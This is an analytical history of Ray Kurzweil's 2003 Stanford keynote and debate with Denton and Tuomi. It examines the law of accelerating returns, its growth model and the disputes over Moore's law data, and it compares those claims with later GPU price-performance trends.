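# Ray Kurzweil's keynote at the Accelerating Change Conference, Stanford, September 2003

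## The conference, the session and the records that survive

In September 2003 the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote address at the first Accelerating Change Conference, a weekend meeting at Stanford University about the speeding up of technological progress. Kurzweil spoke from Boston over a remote link and then defended his thesis against two critics, the biologist Michael Denton and the innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi. His thesis, which he called the "law of accelerating returns", was that information-processing technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. *The Singularity Is Near*, his book-length case for it, was published two years later.

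Kurzweil was 55 at the time and known mainly for his inventions. He had earned a degree in computer science and literature from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970. Kurzweil's *Curriculum Vitae* lists several "technology firsts", including a flatbed scanner (1975), software that could recognise print in any typeface (1976), a machine that read print aloud to blind people (also 1976), and an electronic keyboard whose sound could pass for a grand piano's (1984). He had won the US National Medal of Technology and the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize for invention. He had been publishing books on machine intelligence since 1990 and was used to opposition. In 2002 the Discovery Institute had published a volume that set him against critics of "strong AI", his term for machine intelligence that matches the full range of human intelligence.

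The conference's organisers used two terms loosely throughout its publicity. The first is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year; in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. *Technological Acceleration* (Emerson, 2003), a press release for the conference, gave a third version, "the apparent doubling of computer power every 18-24 months". Over a decade, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, about a hundredfold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. "Computer power" is also a different quantity from the number of components, and confusing the two was one of the things Tuomi had come to criticise.

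Kurzweil uses the other term, the Singularity, to mean a future period of change so fast and deep, driven by machine intelligence, that life beyond it is hard to foresee. The August press release stayed fairly close to his meaning, describing a change "so great that it can't be understood before it occurs". A few weeks later the organisers put out another release, which Nanotechnology Now published as *Emerging Community Asks Big Questions About Accelerating Change* (2003). It defined the singularity as "the development of human-surpassing intelligence". This is a separate idea, since a person could expect machines to surpass human intelligence without accepting that the resulting change would be beyond human foresight.

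### The conference and its organiser

The Institute for Accelerating Change, a small nonprofit in Los Angeles, ran the conference from 12 to 14 September 2003 at Tresidder Union, on the Stanford campus. Registration cost $395, or $150 for students. John Smart, who headed the institute, had started SingularityWatch.com, a website on the accelerating pace of change, in 1999. Edge's *John Smart* describes him as a developmental systems theorist.

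In its *ACC2003 Announcement* (2003), the Institute for Accelerating Change promised a forum for 300 participants. By 28 July it was planning for 24 speakers and 250 attendees (Institute for Accelerating Change, 2003). An attendee who posted from the hall reported 300 people there, which would fit either the first plan or the second with speakers and helpers added.

The programme listed K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. John Koza was to present programs that evolve their own solutions to engineering problems, and Ben Goertzel was to talk about artificial general intelligence. Also listed were the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, the publisher Tim O'Reilly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Robert Wright, who wrote *Nonzero*. At a "Collective Intelligence" dinner, guests would sit eight to a table, and each table would answer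 one question about the future.

"Our organization exists because accelerating change is a fact", Smart said in the July release. In August he traced a single accelerating process from the stars through genes and culture to technology, an idea he credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Yet the headline of the August release was a question about whether technological acceleration was "a hidden law of nature", and the institute, to its credit, gave its opening session to two people who doubted Kurzweil's answer. They were, however, arguing in front of an audience that had mostly paid to hear about the consequences of acceleration.

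Outsiders were less sure the subject was respectable. In *Accelerating Change Conference*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, gui noir repeated the event's billing as the first in the world on the implications of accelerating change and "the consequences of a technological singularity". The only recent academic precedent the poster could recall was a crowded symposium on "spiritual robots" led by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. One reader asked in reply whether academics were staying away because the whole thing was flaky.

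The institute soon became the Acceleration Studies Foundation. The exact date is unclear, but its newsletter of 24 September 2004, *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2004), used the new name. Smart led two more conferences at Stanford. The first, in November 2004, dealt with physical space, virtual space and the interface between them. The foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004) advertised 42 speakers for it. The second, in September 2005, was the last in the series and dealt with artificial intelligence and the use of machines to amplify human intelligence. The foundation survives as a research arm of Smart's later Evo-Devo Institute. It still holds that acceleration is a universal process, but now adds that science "has yet to validate" the mechanisms it proposes.

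### The session as planned and as it happened

Kurzweil was to appear through a "3D Telepresence Lectern" from Teleportec, a company with offices in Dallas and Manchester. The equipment produced what looked like a life-size, three-dimensional person at a lectern and let the speaker and audience make eye contact. The July release described Denton and Tuomi as "critiquing" the keynote. According to the August release, Kurzweil would speak on the law of accelerating returns, then debate Denton, and then debate Tuomi separately. Denton would ask whether living things have properties that technology can never reproduce. Tuomi would argue that people had overstated Moore's law and backed it with bad data.

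The choice of equipment was reasonable, because Kurzweil had used it before and it had worked. On 7 March 2002 he addressed Nanoventures, a nanotechnology business conference in Richardson, Texas, from an office in New York City. According to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil teleports to nanotech conference* (2002), more than 400 people watched, and an usher collecting question cards wondered why she or he could not simply hand them to the speaker. Jurvetson, who would also speak at Stanford, rated the effect as "at least 95% of the real thing". The report calls for slight caution, since KurzweilAI was Kurzweil's own website and one of the people it quoted praising the event worked for Zyvex, a company he advised, but nothing in it suggests that the system was likely to break down.

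The only eyewitness account to have surfaced is the attendee's short post, typed on a handheld device between sessions. It describes poor sound in the hall and the "utter failure" of the 3D link that was meant to bring Kurzweil in from Boston. Someone in the audience called out that technology was decelerating. Kurzweil must have joined some other way, because the post places him in the debate that morning. The attendee did not record how, but an ordinary telephone or video connection seems likely. It is also unclear from the post how much of his prepared talk he gave before the debate began.

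The attendee left only one sentence about the debate itself, describing a three-way fight among Kurzweil, Denton and Tuomi. The August press release had listed two debates, one after the other. The organisers may have merged them when the link failed, or the attendee may have condensed a long morning. According to the attendee, the speakers argued about whether machines were coming close to human beings in their lifelike qualities, and bickered a good deal over graphs on slides. These subjects match the two objections in the press release well enough to suggest that the first quarrel was with Denton and the second with Tuomi, though the attendee does not record who said what.

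The post is good evidence that the link failed, but weak evidence of what the arguments were. It is one hurried paragraph that the writer meant to expand later, and the writer was plainly more amused than careful. But it dates from the day itself, and the writer had little reason to invent an embarrassment. The same person found the discussions worthwhile at the time and, two years later, still counted this first meeting among the best conferences they had ever attended.

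The attendee wrote after the morning debate, and a reader had replied by 11.19 pm on 13 September, so the session took place on the morning of Friday the 12th or, much more likely, Saturday the 13th. The August release listed the debate as the opening of "a weekend conference". Eight days before the event, Emerson (2003) promised "two days and nights" of networking in a mailing-list notice, *The World's First Singularity Conference*. The best way to reconcile the conference's three calendar dates with those two days is that people gathered on Friday evening and the sessions filled Saturday and Sunday.

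### What survives

The institute planned to leave a full record of the conference. Emerson's notice advertised a $99 "virtual attendance" ticket for people who could not come to Stanford. Buyers were to receive conference DVDs, text proceedings and web material, excluding some portions of the "Speculations" part of the programme. People who attended were to get a handbook, and the proceedings later.

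Web searches turn up no recording or transcript of the 2003 keynote, and no conference DVD or proceedings. A copy of the organiser's archive page, Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change*, lists podcasts of the 2004 and 2005 talks on IT Conversations, an early site for recorded lectures. For 2003 it lists only "participant statements", in which some attendees described their interests and projects and recommended books, possibly because podcasting caught on only in 2004. The lack of podcasts does not prove that the 2003 recordings never existed. If the institute did produce the discs it was selling, some buyer may still have a set.

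Kurzweil's own outlets contain almost as little about the keynote. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003) gave notice of the event on 14 July and offered readers a discount, but no report of the keynote from the same site has been found. The site did cover other talks of his. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil lectures on accelerating change at MIT* (2003), published on 5 December, describes a seminar he had given two days earlier on the exponential pace of change in semiconductors, genetics and the study of the brain, in which he forecast that researchers would be able to stop ageing in a mouse within ten years. The seminar came less than three months after the Stanford keynote and probably covered much of the same material. Kurzweil's curriculum vitae does not name the keynote either. For 2000 to 2004 it lists addresses to the World Economic Forum, TED and a dozen or so other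 bodies, and groups the rest as "many others". The omissions could equally reflect a busy schedule or a reluctance to publicise an event at which his hologram had failed to appear.

The surviving audio of Kurzweil's 2005 appearance is easy to mistake for the missing recording of his 2003 keynote. He spoke on 17 September 2005 at the third conference in the series, which was also held at Stanford on a September weekend. *Podcasts* (2005), a page on his press appearances, presents the audio in three parts: a talk titled "When Humans Transcend Biology", an onstage interview with the radio host Moira Gunn, and questions from the audience.

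The 2005 talk is a different one. Its title is the subtitle of *The Singularity Is Near*, and Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Press* (2005) lists a July 2005 release on the book's debut at the conference. The talk looks ahead 25 years, mainly to defeating disease and ageing and augmenting the human mind. By 2005 Kurzweil had had two more years to work on his charts and answer his critics, and he did not share the session with Denton or Tuomi. Anyone who quotes the 2005 audio as the 2003 keynote may credit Kurzweil with arguments he had not yet made, and will miss the 2003 debate.

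Plenty of writing by all three men survives from the years around the conference. Kurzweil had published his law in essays and books and presented it in other talks, such as the one in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he gave its central point as "the pace of change is itself accelerating". Tuomi had published the paper on Moore's law that the organisers cited beside his name, and Denton's objection was also in print. These texts are good evidence of what each man believed when the session opened, and the press releases show that the organisers expected them to argue along those lines. But the texts are not evidence of what anyone said in the hall.

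## The law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil stated it around 2003

In the August press release that Emerson circulated, the organisers asked whether Kurzweil's trends could be "extrapolated to all computational systems". He had been presenting the law of accelerating returns for several years, and his versions differ so little that the argument is fairly easy to reconstruct. The fullest version, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), includes a mathematical model. Four months before the conference, Kurzweil and Meyer (2003) covered much of the same ground in *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change*, an interview for business readers. The organisers evidently thought the interview a fair summary, since the Acceleration Studies Foundation recommended it on the web page for the 2004 conference.

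### Straight lines, tools and S-curves

Kurzweil usually began by arguing that nearly everyone mistakenly assumes change will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. He called this the "intuitive linear" view. The assumption feels safe because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight. Over longer periods, he argued, technology grows by a constant factor in each unit of time, rather than by a constant amount as in linear growth.

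Kurzweil repeatedly used the human genome as an example. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and expected the whole job to take hundreds of years. At a constant pace it would take 10,000 years. If output doubles every year, they finish during the fourteenth year, and the actual fifteen-year project did end slightly early. Kurzweil also thought that people sometimes expect change too soon. In the 2003 interview he said that dot-com investors had been right about the importance of the Internet but wrong about how soon it would pay.

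Kurzweil explained the growth by arguing that each generation of tools helps people build the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers. By 2003 a designer could enter a few high-level parameters and let software work through a dozen layers of design. Kurzweil thought biological evolution had sped up in the same way, because DNA kept a record of earlier "experiments" on which later ones could build. The first cells took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as stone tools took tens of thousands of years, the printing press about a century, and the World Wide Web a few years. The computing example is much stronger, because engineers plainly do use computers to design computers, while the longer trend from cells to the web depends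 on which events one chooses to count.

Kurzweil's law accounts for the fact that no single technology improves forever. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes each paradigm, or way of doing a job, as following an S-curve of slow growth, then explosive growth, then levelling off. As a paradigm levels off, research money moves to possible successors, one of which usually already works in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Enough S-curves joined end to end, each starting where the last one flattened, form a roughly exponential curve.

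Kurzweil's argument depends heavily on these handovers. Financial incentives explain why people look for a successor technology, but they can't guarantee that physics will allow one at the right price and the right time. His evidence was that computing had already changed technologies at least four times. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil later used, disagrees in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, arguing that there are no exponentials in nature, only S-curves whose ceiling is not yet visible. Kurzweil accepted that there was a ceiling, set by the amount of computation that matter and energy can support, but he thought that nobody would come near it in the 21st century. They therefore disagree about how far off the ceiling is, which is very hard to estimate from the early part of a curve.

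### Moore's law as the fifth paradigm

Kurzweil (2002), in *Accelerating Intelligence*, explained that he had put 49 computing devices from the previous century on one graph. He measured each by price-performance, in calculations per second for $1,000. The machines fell into five paradigms:

1. electromechanical calculators, like those that processed the 1890 US census
2. machines built from relays
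3. vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
4. machines built from separate transistors, which served the first space launches
5. integrated circuits

Moore's law covers only the last of these, and it describes the number of components on a chip, whereas Kurzweil was tracking how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys. He connected the two by calculating that if a chip holds twice as many transistors every two years, and each runs twice as fast, its power quadruples in two years, which is the same as doubling every year. He also counted improvements unrelated to shrinking transistors, such as better processor design.

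Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. The sixth paradigm would be computing in three dimensions, eventually at the scale of molecules. He pointed out that chips were flat, while the brain, whose parts are very slow, gets its power from working in three dimensions. His candidates included carbon nanotube circuits, stacked silicon, optical computing and DNA computing. The end of Moore's law would therefore not count against his account, but a long stall in price-performance would. Tuomi disputed whether the record of chips and prices fits that account even up to 2003.

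It is less clear how far the law extends beyond computing. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil applied it to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". That July, replying to a critic who had raised the slow progress of transport, he wrote that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. By 2003 he was mostly citing examples that involved information. He told Meyer that communications bandwidth and the price-performance of gene scanning were both doubling every year. A month after the keynote, the abstract of his lecture to audio engineers, *The Future of Music in the Age of Spiritual Machines* (Kurzweil, 2003), listed bandwidth, miniaturisation, knowledge of the brain and human knowledge in general.

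The rates varied widely. Kurzweil estimated that technology shrinks by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, halving sizes about every four years, and he thought programmers' productivity doubled every six years. Over twelve years, that makes programmers four times as productive, while hardware that doubles annually improves 4,096-fold. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it gives less support to his claims about progress as a whole.

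### The model

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, because people with better computers learn faster. With a and b as constants:

V = aW
dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start.

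His graph of 49 machines showed something faster. By his reckoning price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. To account for this he added a second loop: as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it. If spending N grows exponentially too, as N₀e^(ct), then knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = abNW, and the solution is

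W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, an exponential inside an exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil's assumptions therefore support his conclusion, but the solution he printed simplifies to an exponential in t², in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. This looks like an algebra mistake, and it matters little because the curve he fitted to the machines is a true double exponential. On that curve, the doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. The acceleration is slow, since the growth rate takes about 57 years to double.

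The assumption of strict proportionality matters more. If discoveries get harder to make, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the square root of W, then W rises only with the square of time, not exponentially. If the rate is proportional to W² instead, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because he thought independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Taken literally, that would make V rise faster than W and lead to this runaway growth, which he did not want. He offered no way to measure W, so the model shows only that his account is coherent.

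Neither of Kurzweil's own versions reaches infinity. For any date, e^(ct) is a finite number, and using it as an exponent gives another finite number. The doubling time shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, writing that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The computer scientist Ed Felten makes the same mathematical point in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that human population once grew by 0.001% a year and later by 1%. His correction is fair and helps Kurzweil, though Christiano also noted that economic output has grown no faster than roughly exponentially since 1950.

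### Twenty thousand years of progress

The most quoted result of the law is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure comes from the premise that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, not from the model of computing.

Set the rate in 2000 at one year of progress per calendar year. It reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. If each decade counts in full at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. That method is generous, because nobody works at the 2010 rate in 2001. Letting the rate rise continuously gives about 14,800. Kurzweil's other figures fit the first method too:

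| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its closing rate | Continuous growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century | 20 or 25 years | 20 | 14 |
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 years | 100 | 67 |
| 21st century | 20,000 years | 20,460 | 14,800 |

The overstatement is modest, and it cancels out of his claim that the 21st century will see about a thousand times as much change as the 20th, because ten doublings make a factor of 1,024 by either method. The assumed doubling time matters far more. Continuous growth gives about 2,200 years of progress if the rate of progress doubles every 15 years, and about 900 if it doubles every 20.

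Kurzweil and Meyer's interview contains a more vivid version, in which the 20th century's progress equals 20 years at the then-current rate, the next 20 years' worth takes 14 years, and the 20 after that takes only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd" if taken literally and extended. However, a rate that doubles every decade gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more gradually and never converge on a single date. Bess's objection would hold if each interval were half the one before, because infinitely many of them would then fit into 28 years, and Kurzweil's wording invites that misreading.

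Kurzweil used "year of progress" to refer to the pace of paradigm shifts, or how quickly new approaches arrive and spread, but he had no scale for assigning numbers to shifts such as the printing press and the web. The amount of progress calculated depends heavily on the scale. If progress is counted in doublings of price-performance, his own fitted curve, extended to 2100, gives the 21st century about 200 years of progress at the 2000 rate, a hundredth of his figure.

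Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, questioned whether any such scale would capture what people care about. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), where Kurzweil had repeated the 20,000-year claim, Dertouzos granted that the number of transistors would keep growing for a while, but asked whether word processors had helped anyone write better than Socrates or Descartes. He argued that human needs had barely changed in thousands of years and that technology empowers people only when it meets those needs. His argument does not refute a claim about the pace of invention, but it does mean that 20,000 years of progress, even if it came, might not feel like 20,000 years of improvement. Kurzweil kept the number, which still appeared when Kurzweil (2020) reissued two of these texts for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*.

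### Lanier and the choice of milestones

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, spoke at the same event as Kurzweil in Atlanta in 2000. Afterwards Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves". He suggested that a pessimist could do the same with space travel, choosing Sputnik, Apollo, the shuttle and the then-recent failed missions to Mars to argue that exploration was winding down. He also objected that Kurzweil's chart of the history of life put the Cambrian explosion and modern gadgets on one curve "as if these were all of a kind". Real trends eventually stop, as did the growth of dinosaurs in what was probably an exponential arms race.

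Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculator from 1901 had better price-performance than a computer from 2001. He said the dinosaurs were irrelevant because a bigger animal is not always better, while cheaper computing is always an advantage. He also argued that transport had stalled partly because communication was taking over its purposes.

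This is a good answer for computing. Anyone can look up a machine's speed and price, and choosing different machines might change the doubling time but wouldn't make the improvement disappear. The answer doesn't work for the chart that runs from the first cells to the web, because somebody has to decide what counts as an event.

Two years after the keynote, Kurzweil returned to that chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He combined fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. Modis had grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones", with a similar result. This removes the suspicion that Kurzweil had picked the events himself, but the compilers may all share a bias, since people remember recent history in much finer detail than remote history. The chart itself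 is also a problem, because it plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. If an event happened a million years ago and the next one is also in the past, the gap between them can't be more than a million years. The intervals will therefore tend to shrink towards the present whichever events are chosen.

### Kelly and the meaning of "singularity"

The writer Kevin Kelly criticized the same chart on different grounds in early 2006. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he argued that an exponential curve has no special point. On an ordinary scale, the curve seems to rise sharply just before the end of the chart, wherever that is. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and a new steep part appears at the end. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's chart of milestones to the present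 and found that it then placed the singularity in the present. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he rejected Drum's extension, because one may not project a straight line forward on a chart whose time axis is logarithmic. He also said that Kelly had mistaken the metaphor, which referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outsider can hardly see in, rather than the point of infinite density at the centre. Growth is transformative because of the level it reaches. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later rise from 10 million to 80 million was also eightfold,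 but it changed how people lived.

Kurzweil had the stronger argument under his own definition of the Singularity, but he had given Kelly good reason to complain. In 2001 he had described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", and in 2005 he wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", though a pure exponential curve has neither feature. If the Singularity depends on the level that technology reaches, then dating it from a growth curve requires an outside threshold. Kurzweil used machine intelligence far greater than that of all human beings combined.

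## Tuomi's objection: has computing grown as the law says?

Any date for crossing such a threshold depends on how fast computing improves, and Tuomi thought that most accounts of the rate were wrong. He had worked at Nokia's research centre from 1987 to 2001 and then moved to a European Commission institute in Seville. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in November 2002, he argued that the law had changed its meaning several times and that the data did not fit a constant rate under any version of it. He attributed the chip industry's fast growth to special economic conditions, which he expected to end. A second paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), addressed Kurzweil's version of the law.

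### What Moore's law counted

Moore's first version of the law was about cost. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, each showing the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component at the time. A chip with very few components spreads its fixed cost over too few of them, while one with too many is likely to be faulty, so the cheapest design lies in between. Moore projected that this number would double every year and reach 65,000 in 1975.

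In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) plotted the most complex chips on the market, which were not necessarily the cheapest per component. He found that complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he split the total growth of about 64,000-fold into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser. The remaining factor of 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", mostly from using space that earlier designs had wasted. Moore expected the first two trends to continue but thought cleverness could add only another factor of four. Without cleverness, complexity would have doubled about every 21 months since 1959. He forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

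Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed about this revision. Moore's paper supports Tuomi, since it reports annual doubling up to 1975 and then describes a limit that "must slow the rate of progress". Kurzweil's position would be stronger if Moore had only been correcting a poor first estimate, because the underlying rate need not have changed. In *Turing's Prophecy*, an essay from the mid-1990s, Kurzweil had also reversed the change, writing that Moore started with a doubling time of 24 months and later revised it to 18, which turns a forecast slowdown into a speed-up.

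Tuomi's argument is weaker where he accuses Moore of a "logical hat-trick" with the 1975 chip. The chip was a memory device with 16,384 bits, which Moore plotted at roughly 32,000 components and then treated as 64,000 in his arithmetic. The complaint is fair but makes little difference to the growth rate. Going from one component to 16,384 in 16 years requires a doubling every 14 months, and reaching 64,000 requires one every 12.

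Moore recalled that the popular figure of 18 months came from a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. It did not come from either of Moore's papers. Tuomi found people applying it to the power of a chip, the power of a whole computer and the price of computing, often without noticing the difference. Each of these needs its own evidence, because slow memory can hold up a faster chip, and prices depend on competition as well as engineering. Two months before the Stanford debate, Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) similarly warned that the law was in danger of losing its meaning, and Mollick (2006) later thought praise for its reliability was odd given its actual record.

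### Tuomi's evidence

Tuomi plotted all of Intel's microprocessors up to the late 1990s, not just the well-known ones. He found that transistor counts had doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family arrived, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then jumped, largely because Intel began putting memory on the same chip as the processor. A Celeron chip released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million because it included memory.

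He also pointed out that anyone drawing such a graph has to choose a date for each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip, for example, became available in 1976, but its shipments peaked in 1983. Graphs of Moore's law seldom state which kind of date they use, and choosing between dates seven years apart can easily make the trend look straighter.

Speed had grown more slowly than transistor counts. The number of instructions per second that Intel's processors could carry out rose about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling roughly every three years, and then stalled for three and a half years from 1982. Tuomi thought this was a poor measure, because instructions vary in how much work they do, but he saw no better one that covered the whole period. Software also used up much of the gain. Moore himself had complained that many things took longer on his 196-megahertz machine with Windows 95 than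 on his old 60-megahertz one with Windows 3.1.

Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" goes too far. In his own figures, transistor counts rise from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling about every two years, as Moore forecast in 1975. Breaking a long series into short periods will nearly always produce uneven rates. But Tuomi was right to reject the version of the law in which the count doubles every 18 months, which would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had.

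### Why the chip industry grew so fast

Tuomi's economic argument is the most interesting part of the paper. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, who later founded Intel with Moore, promised to sell chips below what they then cost to make, because he expected costs to fall. The rest of the industry came to work the same way, building more capacity than existing customers wanted and relying on new uses to appear.

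New demand for chips usually came from outside the industry. Calculators and computer memory created it from the late 1960s, when chipmakers could not design complex chips that enough people would buy. The IBM PC and Microsoft created more after the slump of 1984 and 1985, in which Intel closed about a dozen factories, and the web did so in the 1990s. People also kept replacing their computers because new software needed faster ones. Tuomi wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter", and he expected this to happen in computing once it made up more than a couple of per cent of national economies and customers' actual needs became important.

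Much of this is compatible with Kurzweil's model, in which cheaper computing attracts more spending, which speeds up progress. But Kurzweil considered the process more dependable than Tuomi did. He treated the arrival of new markets as part of the law, while Tuomi saw each one as a historical event that might have turned out differently.

### Kurzweil's reply and a disputed figure

Kurzweil's reply, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?*, appeared on KurzweilAI.net on 23 September 2003, about ten days after the debate. He calculated that price-performance had improved roughly 4-million-fold between 1967 and 2003, which is 22 doublings, or one every 19 or 20 months. Intel's chips had grown from 5,000 transistors to 42 million in 26 years, which is 13 doublings of two years each. The cost of a transistor had halved every 1.6 years. Tuomi's own paper contains a figure very close to this last one.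 Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 35% a year between 1985 and 1996, and so halved every 19 months.

He also caught Tuomi in a mistake. Tuomi had taken prices that fell by 32% a year and calculated that they halved every 30 months. After a fall of 32%, something that cost $1 costs 68 cents, so a dollar buys 1/0.68, or 1.47, times as much. That is a gain of 47%, not 32%. The halving time is

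ln 2 / −ln 0.68 = 1.80 years, or 21.6 months

Tuomi's 30 months is the doubling time of a quantity that grows by 32% a year. Over the 22 years from 1978 to 2000, the correct method gives about 4,800 times as much computing for the same money, and Tuomi's gives about 450 times.

The same slip runs through the price evidence in Tuomi's 2002 paper:

| Prices, adjusted for quality | Fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
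|---|---|---|---|
| Studies available by 1990, low end | 20% | 45 months | 37 months |
| Studies available by 1990, high end | 30% | 32 months | 23 months |
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

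Tuomi concluded that the price of computing had not halved every 18 months, but on the corrected figures it did for desktop computers in the late 1990s. The desktop rows also show the halving time shrinking, as Kurzweil's law predicts. In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling took from Tuomi a doubling time nearer three years and recognized how much that would matter for Kurzweil's long-range forecasts. Over 30 years, computing power would grow about a thousandfold if it doubled every three years and a billionfold if it doubled every year. At a corrected rate of about two years, it would grow 33,000-fold, still far short of what Kurzweil needed.

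The last two rows of the table are harder for Kurzweil to explain. They cover nearly the same years and the same kind of machine, yet one halving time is almost three times the other. Economists have to estimate how much of a new computer's price reflects better quality, and they disagree about how to do it. Some methods showed prices rising. Memory chip prices followed the opposite trend from desktop prices, halving about every 16 months in the late 1970s but only about every 39 months from 1986 to 1996.

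Kurzweil could fairly reply that he was counting calculations per dollar, a simpler quantity than what a computer is worth to its buyer. He showed that computing had improved exponentially for decades on that measure, which refutes Tuomi's doubts about whether it had done so at all. But Kurzweil's three calculations gave doubling or halving times of 19 to 24 months, depending on what he measured, and Tuomi's point was that the rate depends on what one measures and when. Comparing 1967 with 2003 also can't show that growth was speeding up, since two endpoints give only an average rate.

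Tuomi may have answered the reply in a comment titled "Response to Kurzweil". Wikipedia's article *Ilkka Tuomi* mentions the comment, but no copy has turned up, so it is unclear whether he accepted the correction.

### Did the doubling time keep shrinking?

Kurzweil's distinctive claim was that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he put it at roughly a year, and the curve he had fitted to his 49 machines implies a doubling time of less than 11 months by 2025.

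The best later data concern graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first designed for drawing images and now do most of the computing for artificial intelligence. For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 models released between 2007 and 2025, with launch prices where they could find them. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

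| Amount per dollar | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 2007–2025 | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| Datacenter GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2007–2025 | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Datacenter GPUs, memory capacity | 2007–2025 | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| AI chips sold, all makers covered | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

None of these doubling times is close to 11 months. An earlier Epoch AI study of GPU price-performance found that it doubled every 2.46 years overall and every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Price-performance has therefore kept growing exponentially, at about the average rate Kurzweil calculated for 1967 to 2003 or somewhat slower, but its doubling time has stopped shrinking.

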